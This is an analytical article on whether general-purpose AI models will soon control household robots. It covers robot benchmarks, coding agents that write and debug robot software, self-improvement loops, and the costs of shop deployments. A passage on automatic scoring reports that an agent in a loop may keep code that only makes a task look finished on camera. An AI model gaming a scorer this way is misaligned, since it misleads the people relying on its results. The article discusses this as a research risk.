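Anthropic had found a similar pattern before Astra with Embody, a set of tests in which general-purpose models control several kinds of robot. In the results, published in July 2026, combined scores ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for the much newer Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes a chat model with no robotics training that could, on a good run, slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze or move a plate from a counter to a stove, but could not control a humanoid without a controller trained beforehand. The improvement therefore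 isn't limited to OpenAI, although 0.389 still left plenty of room for more.

GPT-6 Astra's improvement looks smaller on Playground's index than in Wang's account. The best model's odds against π0 were about 11 to 1 in August, and GPT-6 Astra raised them to between 16 and 20 to 1. Roboticists were surprised mainly that a general-purpose model could match the best robot-trained ones at all. The larger rise came with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose odds were roughly six times its predecessor's. Wang could not have known about that rise when he spoke on October 12, so it counts in his favour as a forecaster.

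But the second rise may have had a different cause. General-purpose models often control robots by writing code, so Playground checked whether better programmers are also better robot controllers. Across 21 models they mostly are, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that both skills rank the models identically. GPT-6.2 Astra is a big exception, rating 382 points higher than its coding ability predicts, which is about nine times the odds. The surplus was still 362 points when Playground also took general intelligence scores into account.

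The step from Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon was an ordinary improvement, raising the average coding percentile by 20 points and the robot rating by 70. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose by only 7 points, but the robot rating rose by 317. At Gemini's rate, a 7-point gain in coding would have added about 25 points to the robot rating.

Playground believes that the leading labs have begun giving their models extra training on robot tasks, known as fine-tuning, but admits that public results cannot confirm this. Better spatial reasoning could also explain part of the surplus, because coding tests hardly measure it. Williams notes that OpenAI's launch videos for GPT-6 Astra featured detailed 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, which made people wonder whether Astra could control a robot.

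If Playground is right, GPT-7's skill with robots will depend on how much OpenAI decides to train it for them. OpenAI's decision to put robotics researchers in its main research team makes such training more likely. That training would make Wang's date more plausible but weaken his reason for it, because OpenAI would be working on the problem deliberately rather than solving it by accident.

### The Ember-0 test

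The best direct comparison of the two Astra models comes from XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company. According to iFeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), XDOF's benchmark, Ember-0, has 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, each repeated 30 times. XDOF runs six identical workstations in parallel and can complete all 480 trials in a day. People then label the intermediate steps, failed grasps and collisions.

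GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of trials, with the 16 tasks weighted equally. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent. With 480 trials per model, chance would typically shift such an average by only about two percentage points, far too little to explain the 21.6-point rise.

The tasks are more varied than the block-and-bowl tests that made Astra famous. In one, the robot has to pull a towel to bring a soft toy within reach, and in another it has to tilt a tray to roll a ball into a bowl. Other tasks are to find a hidden marker pen, follow an instruction on a red sticky note, and move a potato chip without crushing it. The arms have no touch sensors, so the model must judge its grip on the chip from camera images.

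GPT-6.2 Astra also completed two tasks that no AI model had managed on Ember-0 before, tying a knot in a rope and spreading out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. Cloth and rope are difficult because they change shape with every pull, and one badly timed movement can undo earlier progress. iFeng doesn't report how often the new model succeeded at either task. Even one success in 30 attempts would be a first, but that rate would be too low for a robot that folds laundry in someone's home.

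Picking up bread with tongs improved most, from 10 to 90 percent. Because the average gives each task equal weight, this one task contributed 5 points of the 21.6-point gain. The average for the other 15 tasks rose from about 20 to 38 percent, so the improvement was fairly broad.

The new model also did well in a second comparison on real robots. Jiafei Duan of the National University of Singapore reported that it ranked first within a day among models that control the SO-101, the cheap arm from OpenAI's painting video. A ranking only compares models, though, so the best one can still fail most of the time.

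### Extending the line to 80 percent

If GPT-6.2 Astra's successors improved by 21.6 points on Ember-0 every two months, they would reach 62.8 percent after two months and 84.4 percent after about four, in March 2027. If each gain took 75 days, the time between the two releases, they would pass 80 percent in April.

Equal gains in percentage points cannot continue for long, since a third would bring the score to 106 percent. Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of success are the chance of success p divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

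log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A success rate of 50 percent has log-odds of 0. The same step in log-odds changes the success rate more near 50 percent than near 0 or 100 percent, and benchmark scores often follow this pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 1.06 in log-odds, so its odds of success nearly tripled.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | One more gain | Two more gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains in percentage points | 19.6% | 41.2% | 62.8% | 84.4% |
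| Log-odds | −1.41 | −0.36 | 0.70 | 1.76 |
| Equal gains in log-odds, as success rate | 19.6% | 41.2% | 66.8% | 85.3% |

Under both methods, the score passes 80 percent at the second gain. The scores are still in the middle of the range, where the methods hardly differ, so their agreement is not independent support for the forecast.

Two scores on Ember-0 are too few to show whether the pace from September to November was typical. Playground has a longer record, and its one-year projections for the hardest real-robot tasks start from a success rate of 10 percent. The rate would reach 90 percent at the pace since September, which multiplies the odds of success by 81, but only about 25 percent at the two-year pace, which triples them. If the odds on Ember-0 grew at the faster of these rates, the score would pass 80 percent in April 2027. At the slower rate, it would do so in about June 2028.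 Wang's October range ends in October 2028, so on this benchmark his date doesn't require the autumn's pace to continue.

However, a score of 80 percent on Ember-0 would mean much less than passing Wang's test. The arms stay at their workstations, and the model attempts the same 16 tasks in the same place. The robot doesn't have to find the kitchen, work around a refrigerator door or keep its balance. XDOF expects models to saturate Ember-0 soon, after which it will need a harder test.

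Ember-0 also allows plenty of time for each trial. If all six workstations ran day and night, 480 trials a day would leave up to 18 minutes for each, including time to reset the objects. A person can tie a simple knot in a few seconds. GPT-6.2 Astra took an average of 10.1 seconds to produce each new set of movements, so a time limit of twice what a person needs would probably reduce its score to almost nothing.

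It is also uncertain whether XDOF used the same harness, the software around the model, for both models, because iFeng doesn't say. When the joint research team tested different harnesses with a single model, the results differed by more than the gain on Ember-0, so a better harness could produce a gain that large. If a better harness contributed here, part of the gain came from XDOF's engineers. They might repeat it, but it would be little help in predicting GPT-7's performance.

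The extrapolation is decent evidence that general-purpose models will soon handle many tabletop tasks, but weak evidence that GPT-7 will close the gap. If the fast pace holds, a later version of GPT-6 could pass 80 percent on Ember-0 before GPT-7 comes out.

### Whether robots will still need their own models

Robotics researchers disagree about whether general-purpose models will replace robot-trained ones or work alongside them. The most striking result for Wang's side comes from the lab of Jim Fan, who leads robotics at Nvidia. 虎嗅 reports that soon after Astra's release, the lab ran its existing robot framework on the model and "overnight" raised its scores on all its benchmarks to about 99 percent.

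That figure probably reflects the benchmarks as much as Astra. The joint research team also scored close to 100 percent on several simulated benchmarks after giving the model demonstrations and extra time. Nvidia's Astra agent scored lower on RoboLab, at 74.8 percent, although the best specialized model reached only 51.0 percent, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026). A lead of almost 24 points is impressive, but the agent still failed about one task in four, and the same model failed four times in five on Ember-0's real robots.

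Zhu Zheng, a co-founder of the Chinese company GigaAI, said at a conference in Shanghai in September that companies building robot models and world models had a window of only one to two years, and that language-model companies would very likely "eat" them. A world model predicts how a scene will change, and robot companies use such predictions to choose or train movements. Zhu's own company would be among the losers, which makes his warning more credible than the same warning from OpenAI would be.

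Shen Yujun, chief scientist of Ant Lingbo, a robotics company owned by Ant Group, explained how this could happen. A few years ago, many companies made money by training other people's language models further for special purposes. When the underlying models suddenly went from 60 points to 90, much of that work became pointless. Shen's chief executive, Zhu Xing, was calmer at the same conference. He called GPT-6 a tool that makes research more efficient and said the lasting advantage lies in knowing how to collect and process robot data.

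Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and movement. No current result rules this out, but that doesn't mean OpenAI will build such a model by 2027.

#### Reaction time

Chen Boyuan, the founder of a Chinese physical-AI start-up, thinks robots need a base model of their own. Astra impressed him too, but when he had GPT-6 operate a gripper, picking up a cup could take 40 minutes to an hour. He points out that a delay of 100 milliseconds, which nobody notices in a chat window, can last three control cycles on a real robot, and the scene may have changed by the time the command arrives. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra would not take over everything in robotics because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes.

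The best reply is that the large model doesn't have to react quickly itself. Xu Huazhe of Tsinghua University compares the software below Astra to a system of reflexes. Astra sends the arm a command to move two centimetres to the right, and then a little further if it misses, and that software handles the rest of the movement.

This reply holds for much housework, since most objects in a home stay where people put them. It works less well when a wet plate starts to slip, because a reflex that only follows the last command won't tighten the grip. Someone has to train the fast layer to recognize the slip, which would make it a robot-trained model after all, though perhaps a small one.

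Gains in model speed may not close the gap soon. The average delay on Ember-0 fell from 15 seconds with GPT-6 Astra to 10.1 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Reaching Chen's 100 milliseconds would take about twelve more cuts by the same proportion, which would take two years or more at the same pace. A slow GPT-7 could still pass Wang's test, but it would not react quickly enough to catch the plate.

#### Data from the physical world

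Skeptics also doubt that a model can learn physical skill mainly from text, images and code. OpenAI once shared this doubt. Shao recalls that co-founder Wojciech Zaremba attributed the closure of its first robotics team to the limited supply of robot data and to a more efficient path to general intelligence. People have written billions of web pages for reasons other than training AI, but nobody has recorded a comparable number of robot movements. Brooks's objection about touch is a specific case of this lack of data.

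Wang partly agrees with the skeptics. On the panel where he made his prediction, he said data from real robots remain crucial for the last few centimetres and for raising success rates. Xiang Shaoqing of Sharpa, who spoke after him, described three kinds of data that build on one another. In his account, a robot first learns roughly how the world and a human-like body behave from recordings of people at work. It then practises on a much larger scale in simulation, and experience on real robots corrects for the differences between the simulation and reality.

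This is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-7 might solve everything at once. If Xiang is right about the last stage, either OpenAI must collect data from real robots, or companies like Unitree must add their own through demonstrations or further training. Unitree would have a useful role in the second case, which may be why Wang sees no contradiction.

Supporters of general-purpose models can reply that the weaknesses are disappearing. Playground's index showed no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but the leader's odds of success on them then rose 21-fold in three months. 虎嗅 also reports that many in the industry consider Astra's physical weaknesses temporary, because OpenAI has not yet optimized it for handling objects and could add the missing data.

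But anyone who makes that last argument accepts much of what the skeptics say. If OpenAI improved GPT-6.2 Astra by training it on robot data, the results show that robot data matter and that a general-purpose model can learn from them. If it used none, the results are strong evidence against the skeptics' view. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing how much robot data it used for each model. Until it does, the autumn's results suggest that OpenAI's models will get better at controlling robots, but they can't show that robot data are unnecessary.

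#### Useful work and the reported poll

Jia Peng, a co-founder of the Chinese robotics company 至简动力, accepts that Astra has a general understanding of space and surroundings but says it cannot yet do productive work. He is waiting for a "Claude Code moment", when robots become as useful at work as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is to programmers. In September 2026 he expected this to take three to five years, which means 2029 to 2031. His date is later than Wang's, but he is forecasting useful work, and Wang also expects large-scale use to come after the tipping point. They could both be right if a robot passes the 80/80 test in 2028 but takes half an hour over each chore.

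Chen Zhe, a founding partner of the investment firm Alphaist, said that someone had informally polled more than 100 researchers at IROS, a leading robotics conference held in Pittsburgh around the start of October. About a third thought that "robotics research is over". The largest group were pragmatists who regard large models as a tool.

The poll is weak evidence because it reached the public second-hand, and 虎嗅's account includes neither the exact question nor how the pollster chose the researchers. It also took place about a month after Astra's release, when the surprise was fresh. Even so, it is remarkable that a third of any large group of roboticists would agree that their field was finished. The pragmatists may still agree with Wang about the date, because a robot that combined GPT-7 with a robot-trained model could pass his test too.

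## AI agents that write and improve robot software

GPT-7 could speed up robotics without controlling robots directly. Robot engineers write control programs, build simulations, train small models and work out why trials fail, and general-purpose models can already do some of this work. Using a large model to develop the software also avoids the delays of having it control the robot, because its slow computation happens beforehand and the finished software runs as fast as the robot needs.

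### Wang's self-evolution loop

Wang first spoke publicly of "self-evolution" at a lunch after Unitree's listing on August 19, 2026, according to 雷锋网's *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* (2026). He explained it in his speech the next day. As 高 describes it, the loop has six steps:

1. People set rules and limits, and supply experience and tools.
2. An AI agent, driven by a leading general-purpose model, searches recent papers and open-source projects and writes control code.
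3. The agent runs the code in simulation.
4. A large model controls a real robot in a test.
5. An AI model and people score the result together.
6. The score goes back to the programming agent, which revises the code.

Suppose Unitree wanted a robot to open refrigerators. Engineers would limit how hard the robot could pull, and the agent would look up published work on doors, write a program and try it on a simulated refrigerator. If the real door stuck, the agent would get a low score and might change the grip or the direction of the pull.

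Wang expects the loop to improve whenever the underlying model does, which he said happens monthly. He also thinks the loop would use data more efficiently, because it can draw on simulations, real robots and people at the same time. As a company deploys more robots, it collects more test results and can keep adding skills without wasting earlier work.

In October he admitted that little of this exists yet. He told the Shanghai panel that language model training is already highly automated, and that leading AI companies might more or less reach self-evolution this year or next. But he called the process in robotics fairly primitive, because human engineers still train and debug the models, as 胡 reports. He thinks AI could take over coding, training and deployment while people score the results, and that people would have less to do as the models gain experience. In late November, 胡's *机器人企业竞逐“自进化”升温，但卡在真机部署环节*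 (2026) still described Unitree's system as preliminary research.

### ASPIRE and its library of repairs

Nvidia's *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) already does much of what Wang describes. It gives a programming agent a fixed set of tools for finding objects, choosing grips and planning movements, and the agent combines them into a program. The system records the input and output of every tool, with images from just before and after each use. When a trial fails, the agent can search this record for the cause.

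In one simulated task, the robot never reached a radio on a table. The record showed that it had located the radio correctly, but the planner had then failed repeatedly. The agent found that the program was sending the robot to a spot within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, where the collision-avoidance software would not let it go. The agent then rewrote the program to try other directions, and the robot picked up the radio.

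ASPIRE then saved this repair as a skill. Each skill describes the signs of the problem, when to apply the repair and what to do, and some include code. Before a skill enters the library, a separate agent has to repeat the success. ASPIRE also tries several different programs at once, so that it doesn't keep patching a bad idea.

The detailed records helped most, raising average success on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Pro from 14 to 62 percent. Trying several programs raised it further, to 72 percent. These results used Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. On one part of the benchmark, switching to Claude Opus 5.5 in the same loop raised success from 56 to 99 percent. This is good evidence for Wang's claim that the loop improves with the model.

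The ASPIRE framework also produced the "overnight" scores of about 99 percent that Jim Fan of Nvidia reported after Astra's release. 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) credits Astra with 99 percent on LIBERO-Pro and 100 percent on selected tasks from two other benchmarks, but Lu and colleagues' paper reports those figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and slightly lower ones for Astra. The only two household jobs among the selected tasks are finding and picking up a soda can and doing the same with a radio.

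Practice also contributed to the high scores. ASPIRE debugged each LIBERO-Pro task in 15 layouts before being tested in 50 others. On longer tasks that it had not practised, using the older Claude model and skills from 90 other tasks, it succeeded 31 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for an earlier programming agent. The skill library clearly helped, but the stricter version of Wang's test does not allow practice, and 31 percent is far below its threshold.

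Lu and colleagues tested whether the skills carried over to hardware by giving three of them to an agent programming a real two-armed robot, a different machine from the simulated one. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and still had to write and debug its own programs.

| Task on the real robot | Successes without the skill | Successes with it | Tokens without the skill | Tokens with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
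| put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 million | 5.1 million |
| lift a soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 million | 6.6 million |
| open or push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.9 million | 81.7 million |

The simulated experience saved a lot of debugging and turned failure into partial success on the drawer task. But the 20 trials tested only the finished program, so they don't show how often the agent would write an equally good one.

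In another experiment, Astra learned on the real robot by solving a Rubik's Cube. The first attempt ended after 51 minutes and three turns of the cube's faces, with the cube still unsolved. The second attempt solved it in 39 minutes and five turns, and the third took 77 minutes and 25 turns. Lu and colleagues report that the time per turn fell from about 17 minutes to 8 minutes and then to 3.

Astra probably learned less than these figures suggest. If each attempt required about 29 minutes of preparation and recovery plus 1.9 minutes per turn, the second and third could have taken the same time without any improvement between them. On the same assumption, the first would have taken 35 minutes instead of 51, so Astra may well have learned something early on. A person scrambled the cube and reset the scene each time.

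### Agents that experiment on real robots

In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the agents did most of their research using robot hardware. With human feedback, they first built safety limits, an automatic way to reset the scene and a program to score each trial, which they developed from a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. Then, without human help, they read papers, changed the training code, ran it on the robot and studied the logs.

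The agents developed software that succeeded 99 percent of the time at pushing a T-shaped block into position, sorting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. But a trial counted as a success if the robot completed the task within eight retries. If the retries were independent, a robot that succeeds on 40 percent of its attempts would also reach 99 percent. Xiao and colleagues note that the retries were not independent, because the robot could react to its last failure, and they argue that recovering from failure is part of being reliable. For the pins, they also required 50 successes in a row.

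Success in simulation often didn't carry over to real robots. Xiao and colleagues tested three programming agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot, on the block-pushing task. All three solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the movement of the block varied from trial to trial.

More robots made the work faster but less efficient.

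| Task | One robot | Eight robots | Robot-hours, one robot | Robot-hours, eight robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pushing the block | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | 5 | 16 |
| inserting pins | more than 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes | more than 1.5 | about 5 |

The agents in the larger group spent more time reading each other's work, so their robots stood idle for longer, and token use grew faster than the number of robots. Wang has talked about loops with thousands or tens of thousands of robots. If each doubling of the fleet sped up the work as much as it did in the block-pushing test, 1,000 robots would finish a task about 21 times as fast as one. A fleet working on a thousand different chores would probably do better, because the agents would have less reason to read each other's notes.

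A later system, PyRUA-REAL, used Astra and similar models to write, test and revise programs on a real robot. Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91.1 percent on eight real tasks. This is one of the best real-robot results for an agent that programs a robot. The figure measures performance after practice, because the agent explored and refined its code before the final program ran.

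Noematrix's *RoboRSI* divides the same kind of work among several agents. A Manager breaks up the task, a Planner writes the steps, an Engineer carries them out and a Reviewer diagnoses failures. If a robot can't put a cup in a cupboard because it picked the cup up badly, RoboRSI sends the failure back to the pickup step. Once a sequence works reliably, the agents turn it into ordinary code, and recordings of it can be used to train a robot model. Noematrix demonstrates RoboRSI on a real robot in a video labelled 16x, but a video can't show how much the robot improved or how often it succeeds.

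A similarly named system, SenseNova-RoboRSI, succeeded in 49.17 percent of trials on RoboDojo's simulated leaderboard. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the joint research team built the system from prepared demonstrations and Astra's reviews of another model's movements. The team freezes Astra's notes before the test, so the score doesn't measure continuing self-improvement.

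Some companies are trying this with robots at work. 徐 (2026) reports in *机器人打工也懂“吃一堑长一智”？* that AgiBot's G2 robots in a convenience store learn with a system called Genie Master. When one robot couldn't hang a product because its head camera had a poor view of the hook, the system had it bring its left hand closer, look through the wrist camera and hang the product with its right hand. Genie Master reviews such experiences after each working day and uses the data to train the robot's movement model. 徐 calls this the first proof of self-evolution in a real business but gives no figures for how much the robots improved.

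### Pen spinning and copies of real rooms

Agents can also train a robot model entirely in simulation. Zhu Wentao, an assistant professor at the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo, told 虎嗅 that a student gave Astra one instruction and let it run for a day and a half in Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot simulator. By the end, Astra had trained a controller that made a simulated hand spin a pen.

Astra is bad at such movements when it controls the fingers itself, as in Galbot's test with a rotating block. If it can build a trained controller on request, it doesn't need quick reactions of its own. But Zhu gave no success rate and described no test on a physical hand. Pen spinning depends heavily on friction and the exact moment of contact, so success in simulation is weak evidence that a real hand could do it.

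Training in simulation also requires a simulated environment. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that Astra can build a simulation of an entire laboratory from a few photographs. It also describes a more thorough reconstruction by Lingxiao Guo, who gave Astra footage from several cameras and a real robot's recorded movements. Astra worked out the camera positions, reconstructed the scene, estimated its physical properties and put it into the simulator MuJoCo.

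The recorded movements are useful because photographs don't show how heavy a drawer is or how stiffly a hinge turns. Guo's simulation can replay what the real robot did, and if the simulated drawer opens further than the real one did, its friction is too low. Neither account covers how closely the copies matched reality or whether a robot that practised in one did better afterwards. If the method works, a company could copy a customer's kitchen and let the robot rehearse in the copy overnight. That would be commercially valuable, but it would violate the test's requirement that the place be unfamiliar.

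Other groups are automating parts of the same process. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes GRAIL, an Nvidia project that generates objects and whole scenes for robots to practise with. Wang Jiawei, chief scientist of the Chinese company 深朴智能, said on a podcast that Astra labels and cleans robot data better than people do, around the clock and at about the same cost. 虎嗅 reports that Nvidia put the cost at about $88.50 per hour of robot video at Astra's highest reasoning effort.

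### Time, wear and scoring

Programs improve quickly in simulation partly because agents can start again at any time. 机器之心's *具身RSI的真假之争* (2026) compares this to reloading a saved video game without limit. Some agents explore the task, reset the scene and edit their script until it works. A real robot can't restore a broken glass, and someone has to mop up any spilled water before the next attempt.

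Small improvements take especially long to confirm. To reliably distinguish an 85 percent success rate from an 80 percent one, a team needs about 900 trials of each version of the program. If a trial and its reset take five minutes, the comparison takes one robot 150 hours, or more than six days. A hundred robots could finish it in an hour and a half, which is the best argument for Wang's idea that a large fleet speeds up learning. Simulations can also run many copies at once, but a five-point improvement in simulation may disappear on a real robot.

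Trials also wear out the robot. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) lists expensive resets, hardware failures and irreversible outcomes, including injuries to people nearby, as reasons self-improvement is harder for robots than for software. Limits on force and speed reduce the danger, but they also stop an agent from trying some movements that would work.

Li Xuanyi, who leads work on robot models at the Chinese company EngineAI, told 胡 that simulations still can't reproduce real friction, while learning in the physical world is expensive and risks damage. Li's team built a self-improving system on Astra, which Li said did well in simulation and on a two-armed robot. Wang Xiaogang of SenseTime and Ace Robotics said companies have to check every software update in simulation and on real robots before release. Otherwise, an update that improves most tasks but makes the robot drop plates could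 reach thousands of customers overnight.

Automatic scoring causes subtler errors. If an agent writes eight programs that each succeed half the time and tries each one ten times, the best will typically score about seven out of ten by luck. The agent would then build on an improvement that doesn't exist. ASPIRE guards against this by testing the final program in layouts it did not use for debugging. This check takes extra hours on real robots.

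The score can also be wrong. *ENPIRE*'s zip-tie task needed two camera views, because from a single angle the strap could appear to have gone through the head when it hadn't. Astra similarly treated the mug as hung when it wasn't. Such an error does more harm in a loop than in a single trial, because the agent keeps whatever code raises the score, including code that only makes the task look finished on camera. Wang's plan to have people help with the scoring would catch many of these errors, but checking the results of 1,800 trials would be a lot of work.

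### Whether the loop improves itself

"Self-evolution" suggests a process that accelerates on its own. *Who Improves the Robot?* calls this recursive self-improvement and applies the term only if the system changes its own method of improving and the new method produces better improvements than the old one under the same conditions. Few projects change their method, and fewer show that the change helps. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for older techniques, such as training a model on its own outputs, where the model changes but the training recipe usually stays the same.

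ASPIRE adds skills to its library that help with later tasks. But Nvidia's researchers wrote the procedure for finding and checking repairs, and the language model's weights don't change. 物理Ai社's *RSI 是一个好概念，但有些实话还是要说* (2026), which draws on interviews with technical executives at several robot companies, similarly concludes that most of the industry's results so far are ordinary self-improvement. The column also cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that the speed of experiments limits self-improvement loops that depend on the real world.

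Unitree's loop would improve when OpenAI or another company released a better model, whatever Unitree's robots had learned, so Wang's first advantage is not recursive either. That ties this route to GPT-7 as well. The effect could be large, judging by OpenAI's own figures. 物理Ai社 reports that the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Those tasks come from OpenAI's research, and robot research involves more waiting for hardware. But Wang's date doesn't require runaway progress. Robots could still pass the 80/80 test noticeably sooner if agents only halved the time engineers need to build and test a new skill.

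### The panel's exchange on data

On the October 12 panel, Xiang Shaoqing of Sharpa said self-evolution emerges naturally as data accumulate through his sequence of human, simulated and real-robot data. He said companies are developing all three kinds at the same time. Sharpa wants customers to be able to collect a little data with its tools, train the robot briefly and put it to work.

Wang said that Unitree, as a maker of robot bodies, pays more attention to data from real robots. The experiments with agents support using both simulation and real robots. Skills learned in simulation reduced the resources needed to program a real robot in *ASPIRE*, and only real trials exposed the weakness of two of the three block-pushing programs in *ENPIRE*.

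Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab was more concerned about who owns the data, and urged manufacturers such as Haier and Schneider to open their industrial data to robot companies. He said AI can now understand and write code but still has little access to industrial data, which each company keeps locked in its own "drawer". Inspection records, for example, could help an agent learn which finished parts count as good and so score its own work. But these records can also reveal a factory's methods and defect rates, so a manufacturer would want some assurance that a robot company won't use them to help rival manufacturers.

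## From working robots to mass commercial use

Even a robot that passed the 80/80 test would need someone nearby to deal with its failures, and Wang expects mass use to come after the tipping point. In February 2026, he predicted large-scale commercial use in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031, or by 2036 at the latest (TechNode, 2026). He attributed the delay to limited generalization, low production yields for core components and a lack of standardized uses. A better language model would help mainly with generalization, since it wouldn't raise component yields.

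### An ice cream robot over a full shift

Sharpa's wheeled humanoid, North, makes ice cream at a Dairy Queen shop in Shanghai that opened on August 29, 2026. *机器人“手作”冰淇淋出品稳了！ROI转正还需时间* (胡, 2026) describes an hour spent watching it. The robot uses the same machines, tools and recipe as human staff and completes 55 steps, from pulling one soft paper cup off a stack to turning the finished cup upside down to show that nothing falls out. When it failed to pick up a spoon, it soon adjusted its movement and force. It makes only the Oreo flavour. Each cup takes it about six minutes, while a practised worker needs two or three.

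钛媒体's *今年最好的机器人落地场景，可能在上海一家冰淇凌店* (2026) gives the robot's success rate as 90 percent. If that figure describes whole cups, and the robot cannot repair a failed step, each of the 55 steps succeeds about 99.8 percent of the time. This is excellent by the standards of most robot experiments, but the robot would still spoil about eight of the 80 cups it can make in an eight-hour shift. At 99 percent per cup, it would average less than one failure per shift, and a little under half of its shifts would have none. A faster robot needs to be more reliable because it has more chances to fail. At a worker's speed, a robot with the same 99 percent success rate would fail about twice per shift.

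Running a robot for hours also exposes problems that a short test misses. Li Yifan, another of Sharpa's co-founders, told 胡 that after an hour or two the ice cream came out of the machine less cold, which changed how sticky it was and how it had to be stirred. Sharpa's engineers had not seen this in simulation. They recorded the machine after different running times and added the data to the robot's training. The project took the two companies several months. If a future general-purpose model could detect the softer ice cream and adapt without new training, it would save much of that time for every new machine and recipe. This may be the most valuable thing GPT-7 could do for a company like Sharpa.

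### When the robot becomes cheaper than the worker

Neither company expects the shop to earn back its cost soon. Li expects robot restaurants to become profitable eventually, if the robot works as fast as a person, its cost is spread over ten years or more, like a car's, and its price falls from several hundred thousand yuan to around 100,000 (about $15,000).

A simple formula helps to compare these conditions:

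cost per good cup = (P / H + m + w × a) / (c × s)

P is the robot's price, and H is the number of hours it works before the owner replaces it. Maintenance costs m per hour, and an attendant paid w per hour spends a fraction a of the time helping the robot. The robot attempts c cups an hour and succeeds with probability s.

The table uses invented figures. The robot costs 400,000 yuan, lasts three years and works 12 hours a day, 360 days a year. Annual maintenance costs a tenth of the robot's price. An attendant paid 30 yuan an hour spends a tenth of the time on the robot, which makes 90 percent of its cups successfully. A worker on the same wage takes two and a half minutes to make a cup, so the labor for each cup costs 1.25 yuan.

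| Change to the assumptions | Cost per hour | Cost per good cup |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43.1 yuan | 4.79 yuan |
| works as fast as a person | 43.1 yuan | 2.00 yuan |
| lasts ten years | 21.5 yuan | 2.39 yuan |
| costs 100,000 yuan | 13.0 yuan | 1.45 yuan |
| all three | 7.6 yuan | 0.35 yuan |
| all three, but needs constant attention | 34.6 yuan | 1.60 yuan |

None of Li's conditions is enough by itself in this example. But a robot that cost 100,000 yuan and lasted ten years would make a cup for 0.85 yuan even at its present speed, so speed matters less than Li suggests wherever customers can wait. Dairy Queen and Sharpa are considering using the robot during quiet periods and night shifts, when a slow robot loses few sales.

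Once the robot is cheap, the attendant matters more than the formula's other terms. If someone has to watch the robot all the time, the shop pays for both and saves nothing. The table also leaves out charges for an outside model. GPT-6 Astra cost a few dollars per attempt in some real-robot tests, and at that price the tokens alone would cost more than the worker.

### Shops, factories and homes

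Wang expects commercial services to adopt robots first, then factories, then homes. So far, shops have the most robots at work. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that Galbot has put pharmacy robots into nearly 100 stores in more than ten Chinese cities. *A New Store in Hong Kong Has No Human Employees* (Landymore, 2026) described plans for a 24-hour convenience store run by a single humanoid. By September, Galbot was running three shops in Hong Kong, according to 中财网's *具身智能加速商用 Sharpa银河通用落地突破* (2026).

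In 澎湃新闻's *人形机器人冰淇淋店打工，成本、效率、稳定性仍是规模化门槛* (2026), Feng Yuan, who has long worked in the robot industry, explained the appeal of putting robots in shops. A shop handles fewer kinds of material than an assembly line, its routine is easier to limit, and the owner can work out the cost and payback of a single store. The robot also attracts customers. But this makes early deployments harder to interpret, because a shop can profit from a robot that people come to film. Feng therefore asks whether the project still makes economic sense once the novelty has gone. The head of the company that runs the Dairy Queen shop said it had not judged the project purely by its financial return. Li also warned that some deployments merely give robots work that nobody did before.

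Factories are stricter customers because they need robots for work rather than display. Wang has not published the number of robots in Unitree's factory pilots or the hours they work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Wang is holding back wider use partly because the robots need retraining for every new task. A car plant would have to pay for that retraining each time it changed models.

Figure has published more about its work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In November 2025 it said that its second-generation humanoids had run for more than 1,250 hours there, loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts and helped build more than 30,000 cars. That averages about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. 虎嗅 reports that loading at BMW has a 37-second limit, which is far too short for Astra. Figure's robots ran on a model trained for robots, and they did one narrow job. The deployment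 is good evidence that a humanoid can do factory work for months, but not that it does the work more cheaply than a person or a conventional robot arm.

Sharpa has announced the largest plan for services. 金融界's *王兴兴坦言过去十几年最大错误是对AI相信不太够* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the October 12 panel, reports Xiang Shaoqing as saying that the company would put 30,000 robots into restaurants, shops and hotels, but gives no completion date. He added that robots should work in places built for people, without any conversion. In late August the company had announced a funding round of more than 4.5 billion yuan. Spending all of it on the robots would provide about 150,000 yuan for each and leave nothing for research or wages. At 400,000 yuan each, the robots would cost 12 billion yuan. Sharpa therefore needs either customers who pay for the robots or a large fall in their price, and there is no evidence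 yet from the Dairy Queen shop that customers would earn the money back.

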